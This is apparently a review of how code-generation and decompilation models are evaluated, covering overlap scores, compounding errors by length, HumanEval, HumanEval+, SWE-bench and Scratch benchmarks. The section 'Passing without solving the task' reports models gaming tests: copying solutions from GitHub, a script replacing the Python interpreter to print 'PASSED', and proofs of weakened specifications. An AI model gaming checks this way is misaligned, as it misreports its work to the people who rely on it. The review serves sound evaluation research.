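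Sixty-four functions are too few to settle how much length matters in general. In *SLaDe* (2023), Armengol-Estapé, O'Boyle and two others tested the reverse task, decompiling assembly into C, on about 4,000 real functions, using a model also called SLaDe. On unoptimized x86 code, correctness correlated most strongly with the length of the assembly (−0.30), followed by the number of pointers (−0.17) and the number of arguments (−0.13). On optimized x86 code, all three correlations were between −0.12 and −0.16. The 64 small functions probably also exaggerate the effect of arrays, since many of them are variations on the same loop.

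*SLaDe* also reports correlations between correctness and edit similarity, an overlap score based on how many edits separate two texts. The correlation for the SLaDe model on unoptimized x86 code was 0.53, almost the same as BLEU's in the compiler study. For Ghidra, a decompiler that follows hand-written rules, it was 0.01. Ghidra writes C in its own style whether or not the code is correct, so similarity to the original source doesn't indicate whether its output is correct. On a set of simpler unoptimized functions, Ghidra was more accurate than SLaDe but had less than half its edit similarity.

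### Recovering RASP programs from transformer weights

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) decompiled transformer weights rather than ordinary machine code. RASP is a small programming language whose functions correspond to the parts of a transformer, and Tracr compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. Thurnherr and Riesen trained a second, much larger transformer to recover the RASP program from those weights. They hoped that a similar method might one day explain what ordinary neural networks compute.

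Thurnherr and Riesen generated about 533,000 random programs and compiled each one. Each program had 5 to 12 lines of four tokens each, one for the function and three for its possible inputs, or 20 to 48 tokens in total. The decompiler reads each weight matrix as one input token and writes the program token by token. They tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways.

In the first, they gave the model the correct beginning of the program at every step, asked only for the next token, and joined these predictions into a program. In the second, the model continued from its own output, as it would in real use.

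| | Given the correct beginning | Given its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Equivalent to the reference | 41% | 73% |

The model produced far more working programs when it continued from its own output than it did the first way, even though the first way corrects every mistake before the model writes the next token.

Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that a model that receives its own earlier output can stay consistent with it. Suppose a program must compute a and b, in either order, before combining them. The reference computes a first, but the model is more likely to start with b. If the model is given the reference's preceding lines at each step, it writes b as its first line. It then receives a as the first line, so it writes b again as the second. The resulting program computes b twice and never computes a. If the model continues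 from its own output instead, it writes b and then a, and the program works.

In the RASP programs, many departures from the reference are alternatives that work if the rest of the program fits them. When Thurnherr and Riesen gave the model the correct beginning, 70% of the programs differed from the reference, and only about one in six of those was equivalent to it. When the model continued from its own output, 74% differed, and nearly two thirds of those were equivalent. The simple account of compounding errors leaves out these alternatives because it assumes that every departure is an error that makes the next one more likely and moves the output further from a correct answer.

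In the length model, the share q of departures that are fatal fell from about 74% to 23%, so q is not a fixed property of a model or a language. Whether a token is a fatal error can depend on tokens the model has not yet written.

Compounding errors also don't explain the small drop in exact match, from 30% to 26%. A program matches exactly in the first test if the model predicts every token correctly given the correct tokens before it. A model that always picks the most probable token will then write the same program on its own, because its own output matches the correct program at every step. Both tests should therefore give the same share of exact matches, so the difference must have another source, such as randomness in how the model chose its tokens.

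These results do not show that earlier mistakes are harmless in general. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes made later answers worse in a running total, where each step has only one right answer and consistency with a wrong one does not help. The joined programs are also artificial, and no one would use them in practice. Only 41% of them worked, although about 85% had at least 90% of their tokens right and none had fewer than 68%.

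Equivalence is also easier to achieve with random RASP programs than with ordinary code. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% were duplicates as text. Different programs may even compile to the same weights, and then the decompiler cannot determine which one is the reference.

In one published example, the reference applies `abs(x)` to a value and the model's program applies `x if x > 0 else 0`. The two expressions differ for negative numbers, but the value is a count, so it is never negative.

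### When resemblance is a good guide

The working assembly programs have an average BLEU score of 95.6, so they closely resemble their references, but none is identical to its reference. About 64% of the working RASP programs differ from their references, and a few changed tokens make up a large part of a program of only 20 to 48 tokens.

The difference comes from how many correct outputs each task allows. GCC without optimizations translates each C construct in much the same way every time, and the neural compiler was trained on half a million examples of GCC's output. Nearly every input therefore has one right answer, and a departure from it is usually an error. The decompiler works from the weights of a compiled transformer, which don't fully determine the program's text, so an overlap score counts valid differences in the text as errors.

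*CoDe-R* (Zhang and Li, 2026) uses this property of compiled code. Its decompiler writes two versions of a C function and must choose between them without the original source. It compiles both and uses BLEU to compare their assembly with the original assembly. Compiling removes many differences of style, such as variable names, so the remaining differences are more likely to matter.

An overlap score can't be computed without a reference program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs in a RASP-like language from small transformers. These transformers had learned their tasks by training, so they had no reference programs. The researchers accepted an extracted program if its predictions matched the transformer's on at least 90% of inputs. They often found short programs for transformers that also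 worked on inputs longer than those in training, but not for transformers that failed on longer inputs.

### Later results by length

General-purpose models were still poor compilers a few years after the C-to-x86 study. *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 20 numerical C functions. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced working x86 assembly in 28% of attempts, and most of its failures did not assemble. It did better on ARM processors, at 35%, and on RISC-V, at 32%. Programs for these two tend to be longer because each instruction does less, but the simpler instructions were apparently easy enough to generate correctly that they more than made up for the extra length.

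Results by length are clearer for decompilers. *ATLAS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translated machine code into LLVM IR, a form that compilers use between source code and assembly. General-purpose models working alone got an average of 40% right on functions of 2 to 20 instructions. For functions of more than 60 instructions, Gemini 3 got 31% right and the others got less than 9%.

Their own system, ATLAS, looks up similar code and uses a compiler and tests to repair its output. It got every function of 60 to 80 instructions right, and 73% of those with 140 or more. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to an accumulation of small logic errors, because the long outputs still compiled and kept most of the original structure.

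Edit similarity was a poor guide to whether ATLAS's functions worked. Nearly all functions of up to 20 instructions worked, but their similarity to the reference was only 49%. Of the functions with more than 200 instructions, 77% worked, and similarity was 44%. Repair raised the share of working functions from 57% to 94.5%, but raised similarity only from 51.0% to 51.4%.

The share of working functions may be overestimated, because tests miss some errors. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, ran decompiled functions on many automatically generated inputs. Of those that had passed every test supplied with the benchmark, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on at least one new input. For one function, all ten supplied tests used numbers from 0 to 124. The versions from two decompilers passed all ten, but matched the original on only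 70 and 66 of 100 new inputs.

The strongest recent models can edit machine code directly, without assembly. In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave six models a small compiled program as raw bits and asked them to change what it does by editing the bits. Each model had one attempt and no tools. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 98% of runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 48%, or 98% when it also received a listing of the program's instructions.

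The other four models solved at most 38% of runs even with the listing, and did worse when the compiler's version of the change affected more bytes. With the listing, the two best models stayed accurate at every size up to the maximum of 49 bytes, which is only about a dozen instructions.

Claude Opus 5.5 failed 11 of its 1,000 runs, and in ten of those its edit differed from the compiler's by one bit. The files average about 12,200 bits, so a failed file can match the reference in 99.99% of its bits. About half of the model's working edits to instructions changed fewer bytes than the compiler did, so the resulting programs are correct but differ from the reference.

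## HumanEval: overlapping BLEU scores, chained instructions and incomplete tests

Translators and decompilers work from a program that already determines what the output must do, but most people who use a coding model describe what they want in words. Chen and colleagues created HumanEval to test this kind of programming. Each of its 164 problems gives the first line of a Python function and a short description, and the model writes the rest. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, which contains solutions to many published exercises. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

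In 2021, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval's problems with one attempt at each, and 72.3% when it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to be correct. GPT-3, the general-purpose model it was developed from, solved none. HumanEval is now too easy to separate the leading models. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it as effectively saturated, with frontier models scoring above 90%.

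The difficulty of a problem for Codex depended only partly on the length of its solution. Codex had a 90% chance of correctly adding 1 to every number in a list, which takes about ten tokens. It had a 17% chance of correctly summing the odd numbers in even positions, which takes one line of about 35 tokens. If the error rate per token were the same for both solutions, its chance on the second problem would be 69%.

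### BLEU scores of right and wrong programs

Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's samples against the reference solutions. For four randomly chosen problems, they plotted the scores of correct and wrong programs separately. The two distributions overlapped considerably, and Chen and colleagues report that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

Two of the published samples show how a wrong program can get a higher BLEU score than a correct one. Both are meant to decide whether a number n is prime. The first tries every divisor from 2 up to n − 1, but it wrongly classifies 1 as prime because there are no divisors to try. The second correctly handles small and even numbers separately, then tests only odd divisors up to the square root of n. If the reference is the first sample with two lines added at the start, `if n < 2:` and `return False`, the wrong program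 has a BLEU score of 71.7, losing points only for being too short, while the correct one scores 27.0.

Because the scores overlap, no BLEU cutoff fully separates right from wrong programs on those four problems. We can't judge from this how informative BLEU is, because Chen and colleagues give no correlation figure and show no other problems. Scores can overlap even when BLEU is closely related to correctness. In the C-to-x86 study, a working function scored higher than a failed one 95% of the time, yet the two groups overlapped. Some of Codex's "correct" programs may also have errors that an average of 7.7 tests per problem didn't catch, which would make the two groups' scores look more alike.

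Liu, Pinckney and colleagues repeated the experiment in *VerilogEval* (2023) with Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They found the same overlap, but they show it for only two of their 156 problems and give no correlation either.

BLEU does even worse in a comparison across problems. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from programming websites. They compared each generated program with every human solution to its problem and kept the highest BLEU score. The average BLEU score of GPT-Neo, their best model, rose from 27.1 on introductory problems to 29.3 on competition problems, while the share it solved fell from 3.9% to zero. A much smaller version of GPT-2 scored higher than GPT-Neo on BLEU at the two harder levels, although it solved fewer problems overall.

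A likely reason is that harder problems have longer solutions, which contain more of the sequences found in any program. But nearly all of these programs were wrong, so the comparison is mostly between incorrect programs. Nogueira and colleagues tested much stronger models and found that CodeBLEU fell as problems got harder.

### Thirteen string operations in a chain

To test Codex on longer descriptions, Chen and colleagues wrote 13 simple instructions for changing a string, such as "convert the string to lowercase" and "remove every third character from the string". Each takes one line of Python. They joined several instructions into one description and had Codex write a function that carries them out in order. Each added instruction cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, so descriptions with five instructions passed 16 to 81 times less often (2⁴ to 3⁴) than those with one. They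 comment that a human programmer who can write a function for a chain of two instructions should be able to write one for a chain of any length.

This exponential decline fits a constant risk per step, with Codex having only a 33% to 50% chance of getting each added step right. If a step takes 15 tokens, Codex makes a fatal error on 4.5% to 7% of tokens. Its error rate was only about 1% when it added 1 to the numbers in a list, and a line such as `s = s.lower()` is no harder to write. Codex is therefore more likely to have trouble keeping track of the instructions than writing the code. Chen and colleagues also asked it to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from x and w, and return the product of all four numbers. It left w unchanged and returned the product of z and w.

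In the Codex experiment, the number of instructions and the length of the code rose together. *PACIFIC* (2025), a framework for testing how precisely models follow instructions about code, varies the two separately. Errors rose with the number of instructions but hardly changed with the length of the output. Claude 4 Sonnet followed over 65% of single instructions correctly but solved none of the tasks in the hardest setting. Compounding errors alone may explain this drop, since ten independent steps that each succeed 65% of the time would all succeed only 1.3% of the time.

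Fang and colleagues compared newer models' results with the constant-risk prediction. They combined existing problems into larger ones and counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right. In the repair tasks, a project contains several bugs that the model has to fix together. In the proof tasks, the model adds the annotations that let a checker verify a chain of functions. In the complexity tasks, it classifies how the running time of a chain of functions grows with the size of the input. The last column below is the cube of the success rate on single problems.

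| Task | Model | One problem | Three combined | Three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Repair | Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 43.5% | 55.1% |
| Repair | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Proof | Kimi K3 | 87.9% | 57.9% | 67.9% |
| Proof | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0% | 35.0% | 83.1% |
| Complexity | Kimi K3 | 63.8% | 48.8% | 26.0% |
| Complexity | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 57.5% | 32.6% |

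The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, comes close to the prediction on repair. The two stronger models do worse than predicted on repair and proofs, so combining problems adds difficulty beyond that of the separate parts. Fang and colleagues attribute part of this to interference, because the bugs share files and one fix can disturb another. They report that in 100% of the repair tasks GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it could solve every bug separately, but this follows from its perfect score on single bugs. Kimi K3's figure of 39%, compared with 8% for Qwen3.5-9B, is more useful evidence.

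When models label a program's complexity, accuracy falls much more slowly than it would if each function carried the same independent risk of error. With ten functions, GPT-5.6 Sol is right 35% of the time, compared with 2.4% under that assumption. The model chooses one of seven labels for the whole program, so a mistake about one part may not change the answer, and a guess can be right.

The decline is not always exponential either. In *Playing Psychic* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 filled in missing blocks of code. Its accuracy fell from 69% on the original tasks to 17% at the second level of composition and 16% at the third. If the risk of failure were constant at each level, accuracy would have been 48% and 34%.

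The type of data also matters. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested models that predict what a program does when it runs. For chained string functions, accuracy fell from 75% at two steps to 25% at five, whereas a constant risk of error per step would have given 49%. For numbers, lists and other types, accuracy was still 100% at five steps. All 13 of the Codex instructions concern strings, so this may partly explain its failures, but probably only a small part, since a model can write `s.lower()` without working out which letters result.

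Instructions unrelated to the program's logic can also interfere with one another. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, asked GPT-4o mini to answer in JSON, a structured text format, and to act as a senior developer, and stressed that the task was important. Together, these instructions lowered its pass rate by 12.2 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The newer GPT-4.1 models did not have this problem.

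The share of successes lost per step therefore differed between tests. Codex lost a half to two thirds of its successes with each added step, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 14% with the second bug and 9% of the remainder with the third. On proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol lost about half of its successes between two functions and three.

### Choosing a program by its probability

Chen and colleagues also tried to pick a good program out of many samples without running any tests. A model assigns a probability to each token it generates, and the product of these is the probability of the whole program. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, and dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives their mean.

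Choosing the sample with the highest mean token log-probability worked better than choosing at random, but choosing by the sum could do slightly worse. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of problems with a single sample and 44.5% with the highest-mean sample out of 100. Using tests to find a correct sample whenever there was one would have raised this to 77.5%.

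Ranking programs by the sum of their tokens' log probabilities favours short programs, because every token adds a negative number. A ten-token program with an average probability of 80% per token has a sum of −2.2, while a 50-token program at 95% has −2.6. The short program therefore ranks higher, although the model was less certain of its tokens on average. Some of Codex's wrong samples for HumanEval are very short, such as a bare `pass`, which does nothing, or `return s.split()` for a problem that also requires splitting at commas.

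The summed log-probability of a program measures the chance of writing that exact text, and a long solution usually has many correct variants. Choosing a variable name, for example, spreads the probability over several texts without making any of them less correct. The sum therefore penalizes long solutions even when they are correct, and dividing by length removes much of this penalty. This is compatible with the length model, in which a longer program is more likely to contain an error.

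### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

These pass rates depend on the tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) extended HumanEval from 9.6 tests per problem, by their count, to 764.1, and called the result HumanEval+. They had ChatGPT read each reference solution and write about 30 difficult inputs. A program then made many variations of these, for instance by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. They ran a correct solution on each input to get the expected output.

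One of ChatGPT's programs shows why this was necessary. It should return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. It sorts them but then converts the result to a set, which does not preserve the order. The elements happened to come out sorted on HumanEval's inputs, but they do not on a HumanEval+ input where both lists are 6, 8, 1.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one program each.

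| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| CodeGen-16B | 32.9 | 26.8 |

GPT-4's score fell by 20 problems, so 14% of the programs that had passed were wrong. Phind-CodeLlama moved ahead of ChatGPT by only six problems and WizardCoder-CodeLlama by only two, so neither ranking is certain.

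More tests help most with moderately rare bugs. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, ten random tests miss it 90% of the time, and 764 miss it less than 0.1% of the time. If it affects one input in 10,000, even 764 tests miss it 93% of the time. Well-chosen inputs can do much better than random ones. Liu and colleagues selected an average of 16.1 tests per problem, partly by keeping those that had caught other models' mistakes. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this small set, close to its score on the full one.

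They also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One function checks whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets makes it reject the 31st of every month. None of the original tests includes such a date, so a correct program still passed. If they had added tests without first repairing the reference, correct programs would have failed. TransCoder's ten-input tests could also fail correct programs if the reference is wrong.

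### Credit for passing some of the tests

APPS measures both strict accuracy, the share of programs that pass every test, and the test case average, the average share of tests each program passes. GPT-Neo's strict accuracy was 3.9% on introductory problems and 0% on competition problems, while its test case averages were 14.7% and 6.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues reported the test case average because strict accuracy might hide improvements in weak models, and they expected that researchers could drop the average once models became good enough.

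Like BLEU, partial credit makes progress look smoother, but it averages over inputs instead of text. The prime-number function that fails only for 1 would pass nearly all its tests, while an otherwise correct function with one missing bracket would pass none. The score is more closely related than BLEU to what the program does, but errors like the missing bracket can still make it fall sharply as programs get longer.

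It can also reward programs that don't solve the problem. If the answer is "YES" for half of the tests and "NO" for the other half, a program that always prints "NO" gets half marks. Chen and colleagues noted that the measure was meant only to reduce the noise in very low scores, and they used only strict accuracy in their own tests on APPS.

Strict accuracy has a similar weakness when there are very few tests. GPT-Neo passed 12 problems that had only two tests each, but Hendrycks and colleagues read the programs and found that eight were wrong. They reported a false positive rate of under 1% because they divided the eight by all 886 two-test problems that the model had not solved correctly. Eight out of 12 is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to trust a program that passed.

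### Weak tests and narrow tests in real projects

Newer benchmarks use changes to real software, which are longer than HumanEval's functions. SWE-bench gives a model the code of an open-source project and a report of a problem, then checks the model's change, called a patch, with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, selected after human reviewers removed those with obvious faults.

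Some wrong patches pass these tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier audits. One found that 12.75% of one system's patches were incorrect but passed, and the other found that an average of 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect across three systems. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used plausible but wrong patches to find gaps in the tests, then wrote new tests to fill them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), all 30 leading submissions changed rank as a result.

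*SWE-ABS* found gaps in the tests about as often in SWE-bench Verified as in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions often span several files. This comparison shows no sign that the overstatement grows with the size of the task. Tests might still be expected to miss more errors in larger programs, because every added condition can double the number of paths through the code. A program with ten independent conditions has 1,024 paths, and ten tests cover at most ten of them.

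Tests can also fail correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve reliably. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description doesn't mention. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so any patch that doesn't define a function with that name fails. In 18.8% of the tasks, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests require fixes for three faults.

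These percentages apply to tasks that a strong model found difficult, where faulty tests are probably more common. The 59.4% is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, which is still enough to hide differences between models that solve more than 80% of it.

A narrow test has the same weakness as BLEU, because it requires a program to resemble the reference in ways that don't affect what the program does. Such a test can also make computational accuracy lower than functional correctness, which otherwise never happens.

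Adding tests can create the same problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the developers of SWE-ABS had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. The paper recommends judging a test suite by both the wrong programs it rejects and the correct ones it accepts.

### Passing without solving the task

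A model that has memorized the reference solution can pass even a narrow test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, but the description didn't. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks.

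Other passes come from the way the tests run. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that one leading model copied solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access, only 237 of those 351 successes remained. They also wrote a script that fixes nothing and replaces the Python interpreter with a program that prints "PASSED". It got full marks because the grading ran on the system it had altered.

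Formal proof does not prevent this if the model can change what it has to prove. The hardest proof tasks set by Fang and colleagues chained ten functions together. On these tasks, the checker accepted 19 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, but all 19 left out required parts of the specification and so proved something simpler than the task. A further check caught the omissions and counted the answers as failures.

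A patch can also solve the problem and still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches by systems from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches for the study, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

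METR adjusted its estimate for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions, but warns against treating it as a limit on what the models can do, because the models couldn't revise their patches in response to comments, as a human contributor normally would. The result still means that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't correspond to solving 60% of problems to the maintainers' satisfaction.

### How much better tests can fix

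Most of these faults are in particular tests, not in the idea of running code, so one answer is to repair those tests. The most thorough attempt has been on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken, and withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. OpenAI adds that such faults are now easier to find because models can inspect the tests and failed attempts in much greater depth.

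Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the tasks. In 141 cases, the tests required something that the description left out, and in most of these they added the missing requirement. In 247, the main fault was in the grading software or its setup. They checked each repaired description by having an engineer who had not seen the original solution write a new solution, which had to pass the tests. They also blocked internet access and graded every patch on a clean system.

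Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. OpenAI reported that the best models had reached 80.3% before the repairs. Some of the increase comes from newer models, but the repairs must account for much of it, since a model cannot reliably meet the unstated requirements in faulty tasks.

The repairs did less to address wrong programs that pass the tests. Dan and colleagues identified 34 tasks with insufficient tests, removed 33 and added a single check to the other. They did not try to strengthen the rest as SWE-ABS had done, so some of the 99.4% may still be wrong. Reviewing the suspect tasks took 23 engineers 404 hours, far more effort than computing an overlap score. The tests still check only what a program does, not whether a maintainer would want to keep it.

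## Scratch programs scored by length

Testing whether overlap stays flat while exact correctness falls requires both scores for the same outputs, grouped by length. Lachaux and colleagues reported only computational accuracy by length. Do and colleagues reported both exact match and an overlap score by length for programs in Scratch, where children snap blocks together instead of typing code.

### The task and the data

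The model receives a description of what a program should do and writes the program as text, with one block per line. Values go in round brackets and conditions in angle brackets. This short program turns a character (a "sprite") right or left when the user presses a key:

```
when @greenFlag clicked
forever
    if <key (a v) pressed?> then
        turn right (15) degrees
    end
    if <key (d v) pressed?> then
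        turn left (15) degrees
    end
end
```

Do and colleagues took programs from a public collection of Scratch projects. They used fixed rules to describe each program block by block, then had a language model reword the description to sound like a child's instruction, without adding or removing steps. This gave 311,648 pairs of descriptions and programs. They tested models on 800 of these pairs, chosen to cover as many features of Scratch as possible. About 61% of the test programs contain a condition, compared with 30% of the full collection.

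The descriptions mention nearly every block, so the model does not have to invent an algorithm. In this respect, the task is closer to translation than to HumanEval. This makes it useful for studying the effects of length, because a longer program has more steps to write down but isn't necessarily harder to work out.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini did the task both with and without 20 similar examples in the prompt. Do and colleagues also trained three smaller models on the pairs: FLAN-T5, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

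### Token-level F1 and semantic alignment

The overlap score is token-level F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of the reference's tokens that the candidate contains. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If a candidate of c tokens and a reference of r tokens have m tokens in common, then

$$\text{F1} = 100 \cdot \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

The precision in F1 is the same as BLEU's p₁, and recall lowers the score for missing text, as the brevity penalty does in BLEU. But F1 counts only single tokens and ignores their order. Against the reference `return (a + b) // 2`, the candidate `return (b + a) // 2` has an F1 of 100 and an unsmoothed BLEU of 0. If a model's only errors are replaced tokens, at a rate of e per token, F1 is 100(1−e) and BLEU is about 100(1−e)^2.5. F1 is therefore more lenient, but neither score depends on length.

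Do and colleagues also devised a score for meaning, Semantic Alignment Consistency (SAC). It compares two programs on up to eleven properties, such as the event that starts the program, the kinds of action, loop and condition it contains, its numbers and its variable names. A property with one value scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a property with a set of values, the score is the number of values the programs share divided by the number that occur in either program. SAC is the average over the properties that apply.

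If a model writes the program above with 10 instead of 15 in the second turn, the event, actions, loop and conditions all match. The sets of numbers, {15} and {15, 10}, share one value out of two, so SAC is 4.5/5, or 0.9.

SAC does not involve running the program, so it can miss serious errors. If the model swapped the `a` and `d` keys, the sprite would turn the wrong way, but the SAC score would still be perfect because SAC records only that a condition checks for a key, not which key. F1 would also be 100, but exact match would catch the error.

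The table gives each score as a percentage. Perfect SAC is the share of programs with a SAC of exactly 1, measured against the reference program or against the description.

| Model | Exact match | F1 | Valid Scratch | Perfect SAC, reference | Perfect SAC, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 3.4 | 83.1 | 52.8 | 51.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4.1, 20 examples | 67.8 | 97.1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 18.9 |
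| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.6 | 94.6 | 96.8 | 80.0 | 17.1 |
| FLAN-T5 | 27.5 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 38.2 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 66.1 | 14.9 |

Do and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4.1 has an F1 of 97.1 but agrees perfectly with the description only 18.9% of the time. Much of this gap comes from how they measure agreement. Since 67.8% of GPT-4.1's programs are identical to the reference, at least 48.9% of its programs match the reference exactly but don't get a perfect score against the description. This is probably because Do and colleagues use word patterns to find properties in the description, and these miss some phrasings. GPT-4.1's programs agree perfectly with the reference program much more often, 88.2% of the time.

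F1 can still be misleading about which model is better. FLAN-T5's F1 is 12 points higher than Llama's, but Llama's programs agree perfectly with the reference far more often. FLAN-T5's low rate of perfect agreement, 38.2%, may be unreliable, though. It rose to 70.8% when Do and colleagues generated eight programs per description and kept the one that fitted it best. Exact match, F1 and even the average fit to the description hardly changed, so the two sets of outputs may have been processed differently.

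### From short programs to long ones

Exact match falls steeply as programs get longer. FLAN-T5 matches 49.1% of the short programs and 8.8% of the long ones, while Qwen matches 74.9% and 41.0%. F1 falls modestly for FLAN-T5 and stays close to 90 for Qwen. Perfect SAC against the reference also falls sharply, because it requires every property to be right.

Calculating a per-token error rate for each group would require the groups' average lengths, but a constant rate makes a prediction that can be checked without them. If exact match is (1−e)^L, its logarithm is proportional to length. The ratio of the logarithms for long and short programs is then the ratio of their lengths, and must be the same for every model tested on the same programs:

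$$\frac{\ln 0.088}{\ln 0.491} \approx 3.4 \quad \text{(FLAN-T5)} \qquad\qquad \frac{\ln 0.410}{\ln 0.749} \approx 3.1 \quad \text{(Qwen)}$$

The two ratios are close enough that the difference could be chance in a test of 800 programs. A constant rate for each model therefore fits if the long programs are a little over three times as long as the short ones, which is plausible. But this is a weak test, because if long programs were also harder per token for both models, both ratios would rise and could still agree.

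The errors cannot be independent, though. An F1 of 90 on long programs means roughly 10% of tokens are wrong. The example program has 27 tokens even when split only at spaces, and if errors were independent at that rate, a program of that length would match its reference 6% of the time. Qwen matches 41% of the long programs, so its errors must be concentrated in the others. If F1 is an average over programs, those others have an average F1 of about 83. TransCoder's errors clustered in the same way when it translated to and from Python.

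FLAN-T5's decline may also be partly due to a limit on its training data. Do and colleagues capped its training examples at 256 tokens of output, which may have cut off the ends of very long programs. The cap probably affected few test programs, because FLAN-T5's F1 fell only modestly, and stopping halfway through an otherwise perfect program would give an F1 of 67.

### Length and difficulty within a benchmark

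In most coding tasks, longer programs also solve harder problems. One way to separate length from difficulty is to compare programs for problems of similar difficulty. Tian and Zhang did this in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2025), using LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems labelled easy, medium or hard. The table gives the average length of the programs their models wrote, probably in characters.

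| Level | Passed | Failed | Failed ÷ passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 294 | 418 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 475 | 664 | 1.4 |
| Hard | 400 | 784 | 2.0 |

Failed programs are longer at every level. Tian and Zhang attribute this to what they call attention dilution. Attention is the weight that a transformer gives to each earlier token when it chooses the next one. In the five models they examined, the share of attention on the prompt fell as the models wrote more code. They argue that the user's request therefore has gradually less influence on what a model writes.

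Some decline in this share is unavoidable because the attention weights are divided among more tokens as the output grows. If a model paid equal attention to every token, a 100-token prompt would get half of the attention after 100 tokens of output and a fifth after 400, so a falling share does not by itself show that the model is making too little use of the prompt.

Tian and Zhang found better evidence by increasing the prompt's influence. They had each model score the possible next tokens with the prompt visible and with it hidden, then exaggerated the difference between the two sets of scores. This raised pass@1 on HumanEval by an average of 4.7 points. In a separate comparison, the gain was 1.1 points for problems with the shortest third of prompts and 11.7 points for those with the longest third. So the models probably did overlook parts of their prompts. But this comparison measured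 the effect of prompt length rather than output length, and the models also had more room to improve on the long prompts, where they had solved only 31% of problems.

Difficulty can also explain why the failed programs were longer, because problems within each level vary in difficulty. Tian and Zhang's models solved only 1% to 12% of LiveCodeBench problems, so the programs that passed were probably for the easiest problems at each level. Passing programs were shorter for hard problems than for medium ones, which suggests the models solved the hard problems that had short solutions.

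*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of LiveCodeBench, analysed 65,663 programs by 73 models. Its figures for ten leading models allow a comparison within each model. On medium problems, the correct programs were shorter than the average program for all ten, and on hard problems for eight. Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs for hard problems averaged 46 lines, while its correct ones averaged 39. When all 73 models were pooled, passing programs were longer on average than failing ones. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but the more accurate models tend to write longer programs, and they contribute more of the passing ones.

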